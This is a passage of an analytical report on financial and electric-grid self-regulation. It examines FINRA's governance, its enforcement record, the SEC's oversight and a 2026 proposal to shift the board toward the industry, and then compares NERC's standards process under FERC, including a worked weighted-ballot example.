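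Critics on the other side say that FINRA is no longer a form of self-regulation. Law professors William Birdthistle and Todd Henderson argued in *Becoming a Fifth Branch* (2013) that the SEC's growing control had turned bodies like FINRA into something close to government agencies, without the legal limits that agencies face. Hester Peirce, who became an SEC commissioner in 2018, similarly argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2015) that FINRA is not properly accountable to either the industry or the public.

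FINRA sets its own budget, funds it mostly with fees on the firms it regulates, and is not covered by the federal open-records law. A government agency with the same power over brokers would have to follow that law and the federal laws on rulemaking procedure. Congress would normally control the agency's budget, and the president would choose its leaders.

FINRA's board also meets in private, while the SEC's commissioners must generally meet in public, with exceptions for sensitive business. David Burton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted FINRA to do the same. He complained in InvestmentNews' *Finra's Board of Governors lacks transparency, critics say* (2018) that FINRA offered only a brief video summary after each board meeting. FINRA had begun to post more information about the board by then.

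Peirce and the two professors have the better argument about who picks the governors. Member firms elect seven of the 22 governors, and the board itself chooses the other 15, or about two thirds. Neither the president nor Congress nor the SEC chooses any of them, and the SEC can't replace a governor just because it thinks someone else would serve investors better.

The public governors are therefore public only in the sense that they are outsiders, since the public did not choose them. They may well be good at the job, but investors cannot vote on who speaks for them or remove a governor who does it badly. An SRO could avoid this by letting public officials fill the public seats. Congress did something similar in 2002 when it created a private board to oversee company auditors and had the SEC appoint its members.

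### The November 2026 proposal

FINRA has asked the SEC to let it reverse the balance between public and industry members on its board. It filed the proposal, SR-FINRA-2026-024, on November 2, 2026, and the SEC published notice eight days later. The filing would amend FINRA's by-laws, those of its regulatory subsidiary, its plan for delegating work to subsidiaries and its certificate of incorporation. The terms below come from Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), except the current public share, which is based on the 22-member board.

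| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Size the by-laws allow | 16 to 25 | 13 to 20 |
| Balance | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Industry governors lead by one or two |
| Public share, leaving out the chief executive | 52.4% | 41.7% to 47.4% |
| Longest consecutive service | Six years | Nine years |
| Audit Committee | Public majority and chair | No change |

The percentages follow from the other terms. The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. Not counting the chief executive, the public share would be five out of twelve, or 41.7 percent. The largest would have ten industry and nine public governors, for a public share of nine out of nineteen, or 47.4 percent. The industry would have no more than the ten seats it has today, so its lead would come entirely from cutting the number of public governors from at least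 11 to between five and nine.

Industry governors could win every vote by themselves if they outnumbered public governors by two, but not if they outnumbered them by only one. On a board of seven industry governors, five public governors and a chief executive, the industry would have a majority. With a sixth public governor, the industry would have exactly half the board, and the chief executive could join the public governors to force a tie.

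Industry governors could also form a majority on the nominations, finance, regulatory policy and executive committees. The change to the nominations committee seems the most serious. The industry already has a large say in who represents the public. Under the proposal, an industry-majority committee could pick the candidates and an industry-majority board could appoint them. The five to nine remaining public governors would then owe their seats to the industry governors they are meant to balance.

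FINRA's main argument is that circumstances have changed since 1996, when the SEC acted against the NASD, which both ran the Nasdaq stock market and regulated its dealers. FINRA no longer owns Nasdaq. That removed one serious conflict, because the NASD had a commercial reason to keep Nasdaq's dealers happy. But the SEC's finding concerned the dealers' influence over regulation, and brokers have reasons to want lenient regulation no matter who owns the market.

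FINRA also says that the change would make the board more efficient, bring in a wider range of firms and help it use industry expertise better. A smaller board might well be more efficient. Seven to ten industry seats seem unlikely to represent more kinds of firm than ten do, although FINRA could fill them more flexibly. The board also doesn't need an industry majority to hear from experts. It already has ten industry governors, and according to FINRA's policy agenda, advisory committees comment on proposed rules before the board votes on them.

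Finally, FINRA argues that professional staff would still decide which cases to bring, independent adjudicators would still hear them, and the SEC would still supervise the whole organization. These safeguards would protect against a repeat of 1996, when the main failure was in enforcement, but they would do much less to protect the content of the rules. The board approves proposed rules before they go to the SEC, so the industry would gain the most influence where the SEC leaves FINRA to choose between lenient and strict rules.

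A defender of the proposal could reply that self-regulation is supposed to give the firms that pay for a regulator and have to obey it a strong voice in running it, and that a board they control would at least answer to someone. That partly answers Peirce's criticism, but investors would have fewer representatives and still no say in choosing them.

On October 12, three weeks before the filing, FINRA published an agenda of regulatory priorities that listed 21 projects. The list did not include the board overhaul, but the agenda deals mainly with rules for brokers rather than FINRA's own governance.

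In early December 2026 the proposal was still before the SEC. The first deadline for a decision should fall around the end of the year, but the SEC has until about July 2027 if it uses every extension. An industry-led board could meet the Exchange Act's few requirements for board membership, so the SEC would have to rely on the Act's broader language about protecting investors and the public interest to reject the proposal.

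The 1996 order still requires that at least half the seats on FINRA's board and nominating committee go to people from outside the industry, so FINRA has applied separately for relief from that undertaking. The Exchange Act does not oblige the SEC to grant it. If the SEC approved the new by-laws but refused the relief, FINRA would still have to meet the one-half requirement.

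## FINRA's record and the SEC's oversight of it

FINRA began work in July 2007. Within two years it had to explain why its inspectors, and the NASD's before them, had missed two of the largest frauds in American history, which the SEC had also missed. These failures raise separate questions about how well FINRA polices brokers and how well the SEC oversees FINRA.

### Stanford and Madoff

Allen Stanford's brokerage firm sold certificates of deposit (CDs) from his own offshore bank. Bernard Madoff ran a well-known market-making firm and also took money from investors for trades that never happened. Both men ran Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money.

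In April 2009 FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to find out what had gone wrong with its examination program. Charles Bowsher, a former head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, chaired the committee. Its lawyers read six years of inspection files and interviewed FINRA staff 60 times, but they did not question the SEC or the firms because court cases were still under way. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) harshly criticized FINRA's handling of the Stanford case.

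Customers held about $1.5 billion of the CDs in late 2004. Between 2003 and 2005 the NASD received credible warnings about the CDs from at least five sources. One was the SEC's Fort Worth office, which sent a five-page letter in July 2005 explaining why the bank's supposed investment strategy could not have produced such high and steady returns. The NASD's Dallas office cut its fraud inquiry short because it doubted that an offshore CD was a "security" under federal law. It fined the firm $10,000 for advertising violations.

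FINRA did not open a fraud investigation until January 2008, and the Dallas office did not send the SEC's letter to senior managers in Washington until December 2008. The scheme had grown to about $7.2 billion by the time the SEC shut it down in February 2009.

Most of the causes were mundane. FINRA had no rule for passing very serious allegations up to senior managers. It had no database that showed an inspector every complaint about a firm, so no employee knew of all the warnings about Stanford. It spent most of its effort on routine inspections, which are useful for checking a firm's capital but poor at finding complex fraud. Jurisdiction was a smaller obstacle than the Dallas staff believed. Bowsher and colleagues found that some inspectors were unsure how far their authority went and had not been trained well enough to find other grounds for a case.

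FINRA had a better excuse for missing Madoff's fraud. It took place in his firm's investment advisory business, and Congress had left the regulation of investment advisers to the SEC and the states. The committee found no evidence that anyone had tipped FINRA off. Madoff kept the advisory business on a separate floor with separate bank accounts and told FINRA that the firm had no customer accounts.

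FINRA still had leads on Madoff. In 2006 the SEC made his firm register as an adviser, and the details went into a database that FINRA ran under contract, but FINRA's inspectors had no direct access to it. They did see large, regular payments from Madoff to Cohmad, which shared his offices and brought in investors, and in 2007 they saw odd commissions from a London affiliate, but they didn't pursue either. FINRA or the NASD had inspected Madoff's brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, but those inspections relied almost entirely on what a firm chose to report.

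The SEC, a government agency with wider powers, did no better, so private regulation does not deserve all the blame. The SEC had jurisdiction over Madoff's advisory business and had received detailed complaints about it. A review for its inspector general, published by the SEC (2009), found that its examiners never checked Madoff's claimed trading volume against an independent source, which would probably have exposed the fraud. In 2010 the inspector general reported that the Fort Worth examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997, years before the SEC's enforcement staff took the case seriously. But in these two cases the industry body did not notice what officials missed, although defenders of self-regulation usually say it will because it knows the business.

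In *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum*, FINRA's then chief executive accepted that investors needed a more comprehensive response to fraud. FINRA set up a fraud unit. The committee also wanted Congress to give FINRA authority over investment advisers, but a House bill to do so stalled in 2012.

### Brokers with bad records

Two enormous frauds are weak evidence of how FINRA handles ordinary misconduct. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied ordinary misconduct in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), using BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of brokers' histories. Their data covered about 1.2 million people registered at some point between 2005 and 2015. They counted an adviser as having a misconduct record after events such as a customer complaint that ended in a settlement or award, a regulatory sanction, a criminal conviction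 or a dismissal over alleged wrongdoing.

About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms the share was above 15 percent. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms with worse records than the ones they had left.

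The figures include some weak complaints that firms settled to save legal costs, and they omit misconduct that nobody reported. Egan, Matvos and Seru could do the study only because FINRA collects and publishes these records. The finding about repeat offenders is still awkward for FINRA, which decides who may stay registered and has the best predictor of future misconduct in its own files. In 2021 the SEC approved a rule that lets FINRA require firms that hire unusually many repeat offenders to set money aside or accept limits on their business.

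BrokerCheck is also missing some complaints, because brokers can ask arbitrators to recommend deleting them. FINRA calls this "expungement" and describes it as an extraordinary remedy. *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), by Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, examines 6,660 requests from 2007 to 2016. Brokers tried to delete about 12 percent of the allegations against them and won 84 percent of the requests that arbitrators decided on the merits.

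Honigsberg and Jacob also found that brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The gap would probably be much smaller if arbitrators had been removing only false complaints, though some of it might remain because brokers who deal with many small investors attract more complaints of every kind, true and false. Such a large gap suggests that FINRA's process was hiding information that investors could have used.

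FINRA asked the SEC to approve tighter expungement rules in 2020, withdrew the filing in 2021 and tried again in 2022. The SEC approved the new version in 2023. When a broker brings a separate case solely to erase a complaint, three specially trained arbitrators, chosen at random, must now all agree, and state regulators can take part.

### Fewer firms and fewer expulsions

At the end of 2008 FINRA oversaw 4,895 firms and about 665,000 brokers. By 2022 the number of firms had fallen to a little over 3,300, according to GAO's *SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024). FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year.

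Most of FINRA's sanctions have fallen further than its membership, though suspensions have barely changed. The older figures below come from Bowsher and colleagues, and the newer ones from FINRA's statistics for 2020.

| | Yearly average, 2004–2008 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 21 | 2 |
| Individuals barred | 433 | 246 |
| Individuals suspended | 396 | 375 |
| Fines | $97.4 million | $57 million |
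| Restitution to customers | $105 million | $25 million |

The pandemic made 2020 unusual, and FINRA expelled 16 firms as recently as 2018. Still, its membership shrank by only about a third, which is too little to explain a drop from 21 expulsions to two. Brokers may be behaving better, or FINRA may be catching less misconduct or punishing it more lightly. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which, because a regulator that deters misconduct well and one that ignores it will both report few cases.

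### The 2026 review of enforcement

In July 2025 FINRA hired two outsiders, law professor Paul Eckert and Troy Paredes, an SEC commissioner from 2008 to 2013, to review its enforcement program. They published 24 recommendations on June 30, 2026, in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes 2026). They based these on their own judgment after dozens of meetings with FINRA staff, brokerage firms, defense lawyers, state regulators and investor advocates. They did not audit cases or analyze data, and they took no position on whether FINRA should bring more cases or fewer.

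The review therefore can't show whether FINRA catches enough misconduct. Most of its proposals concern fairness to the firms under investigation. FINRA would tell a firm in writing when staff refer a matter to enforcement, explain the suspected violations and let the firm argue its side early. Other proposals would set time limits on cases and create a forum where firms could challenge demands for information. The Hedge Fund Law Report wrote in *FINRA Report Urges Stronger Due Process and Transparency* (2026) that some of the changes would shift the advantage significantly toward those firms. The law firm Katten wrote in *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* that the changes would address many of members' longstanding complaints.

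Those complaints may be justified. A firm that wants to fight a case has to go through a FINRA hearing, a FINRA appeal and then the SEC before it reaches a federal court, and many settle because of the cost. The review also found a problem with how settlements are approved, which should worry investors as much as brokers. FINRA's by-laws give the job of reviewing settlements to the National Adjudicatory Council, a 15-member body with a majority from outside the industry. For years the council has delegated that job to a FINRA staff office that is separate from the enforcement department, and in practice no council member has any say before a settlement becomes final. Eckert and Paredes want FINRA to consider returning the job to the council.

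They also want the chief executive to take part in individual cases while they are open, for example by advising on whether to bring formal charges or what settlement terms to accept. Robert Cook, the current chief executive, has said he will engage more directly in enforcement decisions. This weakens FINRA's assurance that, under an industry-led board, professional staff would still decide which cases to bring, because that board could hire and fire the chief executive.

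### Who pays, and where the fines go

FINRA gets most of its money from fees on the firms it regulates, based on factors such as their revenue, headcount and trades. It may therefore go easy on the firms that pay the most. This pressure is weaker than it was on the credit-rating agencies, because a broker can't switch to a competing regulator. But firms can still press for lower fees and gentler regulation through the governors they elect.

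FINRA filed two fee changes with immediate effect on September 15, 2026. One suspended its fee on trading activity for the last three months of the year, and the other rescheduled a series of fee changes to take effect each January from 2027 to 2031, according to FINRA's October agenda.

Fines create the opposite worry. Because FINRA keeps them, it has a reason to punish too much, or to prefer a quick settlement with a fine over a long case that would return money to customers. FINRA responds that it accounts for fines separately from its operating budget, needs its board's approval to spend them and publishes a yearly report on where they went. The board approved the spending of the 2025 fines in March, according to FINRA (2026). Under principles FINRA adopted in 2018, it sets no target for fines and may spend them only on certain purposes, such as one-off technology projects, investor education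 and rebuilding its reserves.

These rules help, but fines can still spare member firms a fee increase if they pay for something FINRA needed anyway, such as a computer system. The $57 million in fines from 2020 was less than 6 percent of FINRA's annual spending, though, so its dependence on fees seems the more serious conflict. Congress could remove the problem with fines by sending them to harmed investors or the Treasury, as happens with the SEC's own penalties.

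### How the SEC inspects FINRA

Since 2010 the law has required GAO to report every three years on the SEC's oversight of FINRA in ten areas, including governance, executive pay, funding and the effectiveness of FINRA's rules. In its first report, in 2012, GAO found that the SEC had done "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance and executive pay, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight*. GAO also found that FINRA was not checking whether its existing rules achieved their purpose. By 2018 the SEC's oversight had covered all ten areas, according to Mondaq's *GAO Reviews SEC Oversight of FINRA*.

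GAO's *SEC Could Take Further Actions to Help Achieve Its FINRA Oversight Goals* (2021) gives the best public account of the SEC's oversight of FINRA. The SEC completed 69 reviews of FINRA in fiscal years 2018 to 2020. Thirteen covered whole programs, and 11 covered how FINRA inspected a particular subject across several firms. The other 45 each re-examined a single FINRA inspection, usually after the SEC's own inspectors had visited the same broker and found something that FINRA perhaps should have caught.

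Those 45 reviews come close to a direct test of how well FINRA polices brokers, but the SEC treats the results as confidential. GAO therefore removed the number and subjects of the findings from its published report. GAO could say only that most findings in each kind of review were "deficiencies" and that FINRA typically proposed a fix.

FINRA generally does not have to fix the problems that SEC inspectors find. SEC officials told GAO that federal law contains few specific rules on how FINRA must supervise brokers, so a poor inspection by FINRA seldom breaks one. SEC staff can refer a matter to the agency's enforcement division only if FINRA has committed a violation or failed to carry out its statutory duties. The SEC had last taken enforcement action against FINRA in 2011, after a FINRA district director in Kansas City altered the minutes of staff meetings hours before giving them to SEC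 inspectors. It was the third time in eight years that someone at FINRA or the NASD had given the SEC altered or misleading documents.

The officials' explanation is not entirely convincing, because the SEC can write any rules it lacks on how FINRA should inspect brokers, or amend FINRA's rules itself. It has chosen to rely on persuasion instead. That may work well enough most of the time, because FINRA needs the SEC's goodwill for its next rule filing, but outsiders cannot verify this.

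GAO also found that the SEC's oversight unit did not measure whether its work improved anything. Its ten performance measures covered only whether it had completed tasks, such as holding a meeting. Staff used a spreadsheet to track some of the fixes FINRA had promised, but had no written policy on which ones to include. Emily Gordy, a former senior vice president for enforcement at FINRA, called the arrangement "a little loose" in InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*, but saw no sign that FINRA's inspections of brokers were failing.

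Under methods the SEC adopted in 2022, it grades each finding by significance and has three goals: that FINRA agrees to fix enough of the important problems, that FINRA fixes them on time, and that the SEC's choice of targets turns up important problems often enough. GAO's 2024 report found that the SEC had met the first and third goals in fiscal 2023. The second could not be assessed because no finding that year was serious enough to count toward it. SEC staff expect such findings to be rare, and they may be right, but the SEC still has little evidence of how quickly FINRA fixes serious failures.

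### Seventeen rule filings

The SEC's record on FINRA's rules is easier to check because every filing is public. FINRA numbered 17 filings in 2025. The count below is based on FINRA's 2026 agendas and the notices for individual filings.

| Outcome | Filings | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the SEC | 6 | Business gifts, day trading, bond-trade reports and others |
| Effective on filing | 10 | Fees, trade-reporting hours, delays to some expulsions and others |
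| Probably withdrawn | 1 | SR-FINRA-2025-010, neither in force nor pending |
| Disapproved | 0 | |

FINRA lists approvals and immediately effective changes in one column, so a few technical filings are classified here by their dates and subjects. The agendas also do not show which of the six approved rules FINRA amended after filing them.

Rule changes that take immediate effect can be significant. FINRA used this route to postpone some expulsions after a court limited its power to expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the case. FINRA labelled the change "non-controversial", according to the SEC (2025).

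At least five of the six rules that the SEC approved eased requirements on firms. One raised the $100 limit on business gifts, for example, and another replaced the rule requiring frequent day traders to keep $25,000 in their accounts. A supervising agency worried about capture should examine filings like these most closely, because the industry has good reason to support them and small investors rarely comment.

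The SEC's approval of a FINRA rule can mean little, as the deadline for reporting bond trades shows. In January 2024 FINRA asked to cut the deadline for most trades from 15 minutes to one, and the SEC agreed that September. Faster reports help investors see whether they are getting a fair price, but firms complained about the cost. FINRA then filed to keep the 15 minutes, as the SEC (2025) announced, and the SEC approved that in September 2025, before the shorter deadline had come into force. Both versions could satisfy the Exchange Act. Between the two approvals, a new president had appointed a new SEC chairman. The reversal could mean that the SEC agrees to whatever FINRA sends, or that policy followed the election, as it should under public control.

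The lack of refusals is just as ambiguous. The SEC may be approving rules with little scrutiny, or its staff may object to bad proposals before FINRA files them, leading FINRA to change or drop them.

There is some evidence that FINRA and the SEC bargain before FINRA files a rule. In February 2026 FINRA planned to file a rule that spring on sending documents to customers electronically. By June it had postponed the filing so that it could move "in tandem with SEC, if possible", and in July the SEC proposed its own regulation. FINRA has also withdrawn proposals. The clearest case is the expungement rules, and a 2026 proposal on failed deliveries of shares was pending in June but was no longer on FINRA's lists by October. These cases show that the two organizations talk and that a filing can fail without a formal refusal, but they do not show that the SEC makes FINRA's rules stricter.

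Comparing the text FINRA's board approved with the text it filed, alongside the SEC staff's comments in between, would provide better evidence. If the review is serious, staff objections should often come just before changes that protect investors. Contested filings should also change more than unopposed ones after they reach the SEC, and the changes should address the critics' arguments. If the review is weak, the text will barely change, whoever objects, and problems will appear only after the rule is in force. The SEC and FINRA do not publish their exchanges over drafts, so outsiders cannot make the most useful of these comparisons. The two bodies could make it possible by releasing the drafts and staff comments once the SEC has ruled on a filing.

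## FERC approval of grid standards, 1965 to 2007

Unlike dealers, who lost business if they stayed out of the NASD, power companies had no comparable commercial reason to obey NERC. They followed its standards voluntarily for almost four decades, until Congress made the standards binding in response to the largest blackout in North American history.

### Two blackouts

The companies on a high-voltage grid in effect run a single machine. When one transmission line fails, its power immediately shifts to the others. If that overloads a second line, protective equipment disconnects it, and the failure can spread across several states.

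On November 9, 1965, a wrongly set relay disconnected an overloaded line in Ontario, causing a power surge that left about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity, some of them for 13 hours. Utilities responded by founding NERC, then called the National Electric Reliability Council. It relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest to get companies to comply, according to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by the agency's staff.

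Companies had a weak incentive to do some reliability work, such as trimming the trees under their lines, because each paid the full cost while its neighbors shared the benefit of a steadier grid. In August 1996, lines in the West sagged into untrimmed trees and 7.5 million people lost power. Draft bills for a mandatory system of self-regulation existed by 1998 (First and Faugust 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*), but none became law.

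On August 14, 2003, a generating plant near Cleveland shut down in hot weather. A transmission line in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, and three more lines did the same. The control room's alarm system had failed, so operators spent an hour and a half trying to understand what was happening while other lines overloaded. The failure then cascaded through Ontario and eight US states, cutting off power to about 50 million people. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

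The US and Canadian governments set up a joint task force to investigate the 2003 blackout. It found that the Ohio utility, FirstEnergy, and the regional coordinator had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to fine them. The task force made 46 recommendations. It wanted Congress to make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable, and said that many of its other recommendations would be easy to carry out once Congress had done so.

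Congress kept a private body, rather than FERC, as the author of the standards. This drew on the industry's engineers, who knew the grid best. It also suited a grid that extends into Canada, where FERC has no authority, because a private body could write one set of standards for the whole continent and ask each government to approve it. NERC later applied for recognition to FERC and eight Canadian provinces at the same time.

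### Section 215

The Energy Policy Act, signed on August 8, 2005, added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Section 215 lets FERC certify one "Electric Reliability Organization" to write and enforce standards for the high-voltage grid. Every owner, operator and user of that grid in the 48 contiguous states must obey them, including city utilities and rural cooperatives that FERC otherwise mostly does not regulate. Unlike FINRA's rules, which bind its members, NERC's standards apply to power companies whether or not they join NERC.

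NERC must file each proposed standard with FERC, which may approve it if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". This gives FERC more discretion than the SEC, which must approve any FINRA rule that is consistent with the Exchange Act. Section 215 sets no deadline for FERC's decision, and no standard takes effect on filing or by default. Public officials must therefore approve every standard, which can leave a useful one waiting a long time.

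When FERC judges a standard's content, it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. The Act does not define the phrase, but it seems to mean less than a presumption in NERC's favor. The same subsection tells NERC to "rebuttably presume" that certain regional proposals are sound, but it does not tell FERC to presume the same of NERC's standards. FERC may not defer to NERC about a standard's effect on competition. Engineers from established power companies may know best how far a tree should be from a line, but they could also write a technical rule that keeps out a rival's power plants.

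In a 2006 order, FERC explained how it would apply the test. It would look for a specific reliability goal, sound engineering, clear duties and a way to tell whether a company had complied. It also warned that it would reject a "lowest common denominator" standard, a compromise based on the weakest existing practice, if it left the grid poorly protected.

FERC can influence the text of a standard only by remanding one that it disapproves, even in part, or by ordering a new or modified one that "addresses a specific matter". Congress seems to have withheld the power to amend standards on purpose, since it did let FERC propose its own changes to NERC's by-laws and procedures and put them into effect after public comment. FERC can therefore change how NERC votes on standards.

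FERC's power to order a standard on a "specific matter" makes this limit less clear. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* (2023) treats the reach of that power and the meaning of "due weight" as the two sources of conflict between the organizations. FERC would in effect be writing a standard if it could dictate every number in it, but if it could only name a topic, NERC could respond with something so weak that the order achieved nothing. In 2007 FERC decided that it would sometimes propose a particular solution to a problem, but that NERC could offer a different one if it worked as well.

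FERC can take action against NERC for disobeying an order. It has also said it could withdraw NERC's certification, but only as a last resort. This threat is about as weak as the SEC's threat to revoke FINRA's registration, and for the same reason.

### Penalties and regional entities

FERC has much more control over enforcement. NERC can penalize a company for breaking an approved standard after giving it notice and a chance to be heard, but it must send the case record to FERC, and the penalty can't take effect until the 31st day after that. The company has 30 days to ask for a review, or FERC can start one on its own. FERC can then confirm, change or cancel the penalty. It can also penalize a company directly. The 2005 Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, a limit that now rises with inflation.

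NERC delegates most of this work to regional entities, private bodies that monitor and penalize companies in their part of the continent. They can also propose regional standards. FERC must approve each delegation. There were eight regional entities in 2007, and mergers have since reduced them to six.

Section 215 allows regional entities to be less independent than NERC. They may have an independent board, a "balanced stakeholder board" or a mixture of the two. Congress therefore let power companies help run the organizations that audit them, provided that no one group dominates. The states have a smaller role. Governors in a region can appoint an advisory body to comment on standards, fees and governance, but only the West has one.

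### The first 83 standards

NERC applied for certification in April 2006, and FERC granted it on July 20. NERC also asked FERC to make 107 standards legally binding. Most were old NERC guidelines in a new format. Power companies had written those guidelines for themselves, and following them had been voluntary.

In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of NERC's 107 proposed reliability standards, and those 83 became enforceable that June. It left the other 24 pending, asked NERC for more information about them, and told companies to keep following them voluntarily in the meantime.

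In the same order, FERC directed NERC to make significant improvements to 56 of the 83 standards it approved. If FERC had been able to edit the standards, it might have fixed some of the faults before approving them. Instead, it had to choose between binding rules it thought inadequate and no binding rules. Approving the standards was probably the right choice less than four years after the blackout.

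### How NERC writes a standard

Anyone directly and materially affected by the grid's reliability can ask NERC for a new standard. NERC invites comments on the request. Its standards committee, which has two members elected by each of ten voting groups, then decides whether there is enough agreement to start work. The committee appoints a drafting team of mostly industry volunteers. The team meets in public and must open its draft to comment for at least 45 days. FERC staff attend as observers and can raise concerns, but they do not write the text.

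A recent change to the standard on reporting grid emergencies shows how long this can take. Companies had to report the sudden loss of a large amount of generation, but the thresholds suited big conventional plants. Solar farms, which connect to the grid through electronic inverters, can drop out in large numbers without reaching those thresholds. NERC published recommendations on the problem in November 2020, and a NERC subcommittee later asked for a revised standard. The dates and votes below come from NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026).

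The standards committee opened the project in May 2023. The first ballot closed that September with only 32 percent approval. The drafting team revised the draft and took informal comments in early 2024. A second ballot closed in January 2026 with 91 percent approval, and in June NERC's staff asked the trustees to adopt the standard and allow the staff to file it with FERC. By then, more than five years had passed since the recommendations, even though the reporting rule required no new data-gathering equipment. FERC's staff say that NERC can finish a standard in four months but usually needs at least a year.

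The board papers list several aims for the new thresholds, including avoiding missed reportable events and minimizing concerns about replacing voluntary reports with mandatory ones. Both are legitimate, but the second shows how the need to win a ballot can influence a draft.

### The weighted ballot

Those who want to vote on a draft join its ballot pool. At least 75 percent of the pool must take part, and the draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. The weighting stops the largest group of companies from outvoting everyone else.

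NERC sorts voters into ten segments. Six are for organizations that own or run the grid or trade on it, such as transmission owners, generators and power marketers. The other four are for large electricity users, small electricity users, government bodies and regional organizations. FERC notes in a guide for the public that individual householders do not vote as end users.

Under NERC's Standard Processes Manual, a segment with ten or more voters has a weight of 1. In a smaller segment, each voter adds 0.1 to the weight. Abstentions don't count toward the result, and neither do "no" votes without a comment. NERC multiplies each segment's share of "yes" votes by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight.

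Suppose that 185 members of a 220-member pool vote yes or no, which is 84 percent and enough for a quorum. They come from four segments, and every "no" vote includes a comment:

| Segment | Yes | No | Share in favor | Weight | Weighted "yes" vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 60 | 40 | 60% | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Generators | 30 | 30 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Transmission-dependent utilities | 18 | 2 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
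| Large electricity users | 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Total | 112 | 73 | 61% | 3.5 | 2.40 |

The weighted approval is 2.40 ÷ 3.5, or 68.6 percent, so the draft passes. It would have failed on a simple count, because only 61 percent of the voters supported it.

A single vote can matter much more in a small segment. If one large user switched from yes to no, the weighted total would drop to 2.30, or 65.7 percent approval, and the draft would fail, whereas seven transmission owners would have to switch to defeat it.

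This system protects small groups from large ones, but it does not protect the public from the industry as a whole. If all ten segments had full weight, the six industry segments could block any draft by voting together, but they could not pass one alone, because six out of ten is less than two thirds. If the other four segments had a combined weight of three or less, the industry segments could also pass a draft alone.

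### When the industry votes no

A draft that fails normally goes back to the drafting team, which can revise it and try again. NERC's board of trustees cannot revise the draft itself. It must adopt or reject a standard as written, and give its reasons if it rejects one.

The board has more power when FERC has ordered a standard and the usual process fails to produce one that addresses the order. It can send the draft back to the standards committee with instructions, call a technical conference, or have someone prepare a draft that does what FERC asked. The last option matters most because it lets the board send FERC a standard that the industry has refused to pass. Under NERC's rules, the board is to choose the option that keeps as much stakeholder participation as feasible.

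In 2010 FERC used its authority over NERC's procedures to order a rule change so that a ballot could not prevent NERC from obeying a FERC directive. The industry therefore has something close to a veto over standards that FERC has not requested, but much less power to block those that FERC has requested.

### An independent board that the industry helps choose

Section 215 requires NERC to be independent of the grid's users, owners and operators, while also "assuring fair stakeholder representation in the selection of its directors". The two requirements are compatible because power companies can vote for trustees but cannot have their own executives serve on the board. Brokerage firms, by contrast, can have their executives serve on FINRA's board.

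NERC had 12 trustees in June 2026, including its chief executive, and was considering a reduction to 11. Membership is free and open to anyone with an interest in the grid's reliability. Each member belongs to one of 12 sectors. The sectors elect representatives to a committee, which elects the trustees and votes on changes to the by-laws. These sectors differ from the ten ballot segments, and FERC considered this difference in its *Order on Governance Issues* (2006).

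A nominating committee chooses the candidates for the board. In 2026 it had eight trustees and four other members, including the chair and vice chair of the committee that elects the board. Sitting trustees thus have the most influence over nominations, and the members' representatives have the final vote. As at FINRA, no public official chooses the candidates or the trustees.

Independent trustees can also have industry experience. One trustee, Jim Piro, used to run the utility Portland General Electric, and another, Susan Kelly, used to run the American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by cities and other public bodies. People with these backgrounds understand what they are voting on, but they may share the industry's assumptions about what is reasonable, even though they have no financial stake in the result.

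The industry's main influence comes earlier, when its employees draft the standards and its companies vote on them. Neither the trustees nor FERC can change the wording afterward, so drafting and voting give the industry more control over the details than board seats would. The industry also helps set the agenda. All 14 at-large members the board appointed in February 2026 to its steering committee on reliability risks came from energy companies, grid operators and trade associations.

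The industry has less financial influence over NERC than over FINRA. FERC approves NERC's budget every year, whereas FINRA sets its own. Utilities that deliver power to customers pay for NERC in proportion to how much electricity those customers use, so a company can't reduce its bill by threatening to leave.

NERC now plans to stop having industry volunteers write the first drafts of its standards. It set up a task force on the standards process in February 2025. Henry, the chief engineer of the regional entity for Texas, writes in *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* that this followed difficulties with standards for winter weather and inverter-based generation. Ten of the task force's 12 voting members came from utilities, power producers and grid operators, and the other two were trustees.

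The board accepted the task force's recommendations in February 2026. NERC's staff would write the first draft of a standard with AI tools, and industry experts would then refine it, according to Shockley's *Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing*. Shockley, a consultant to power companies, worries that whoever sets up the tools will build their own views into every standard before an outside expert sees it. The companies would keep their two-thirds weighted vote, but a failed draft would normally get at most one more ballot. NERC expects to put the necessary rule changes to its board in spring 2027.

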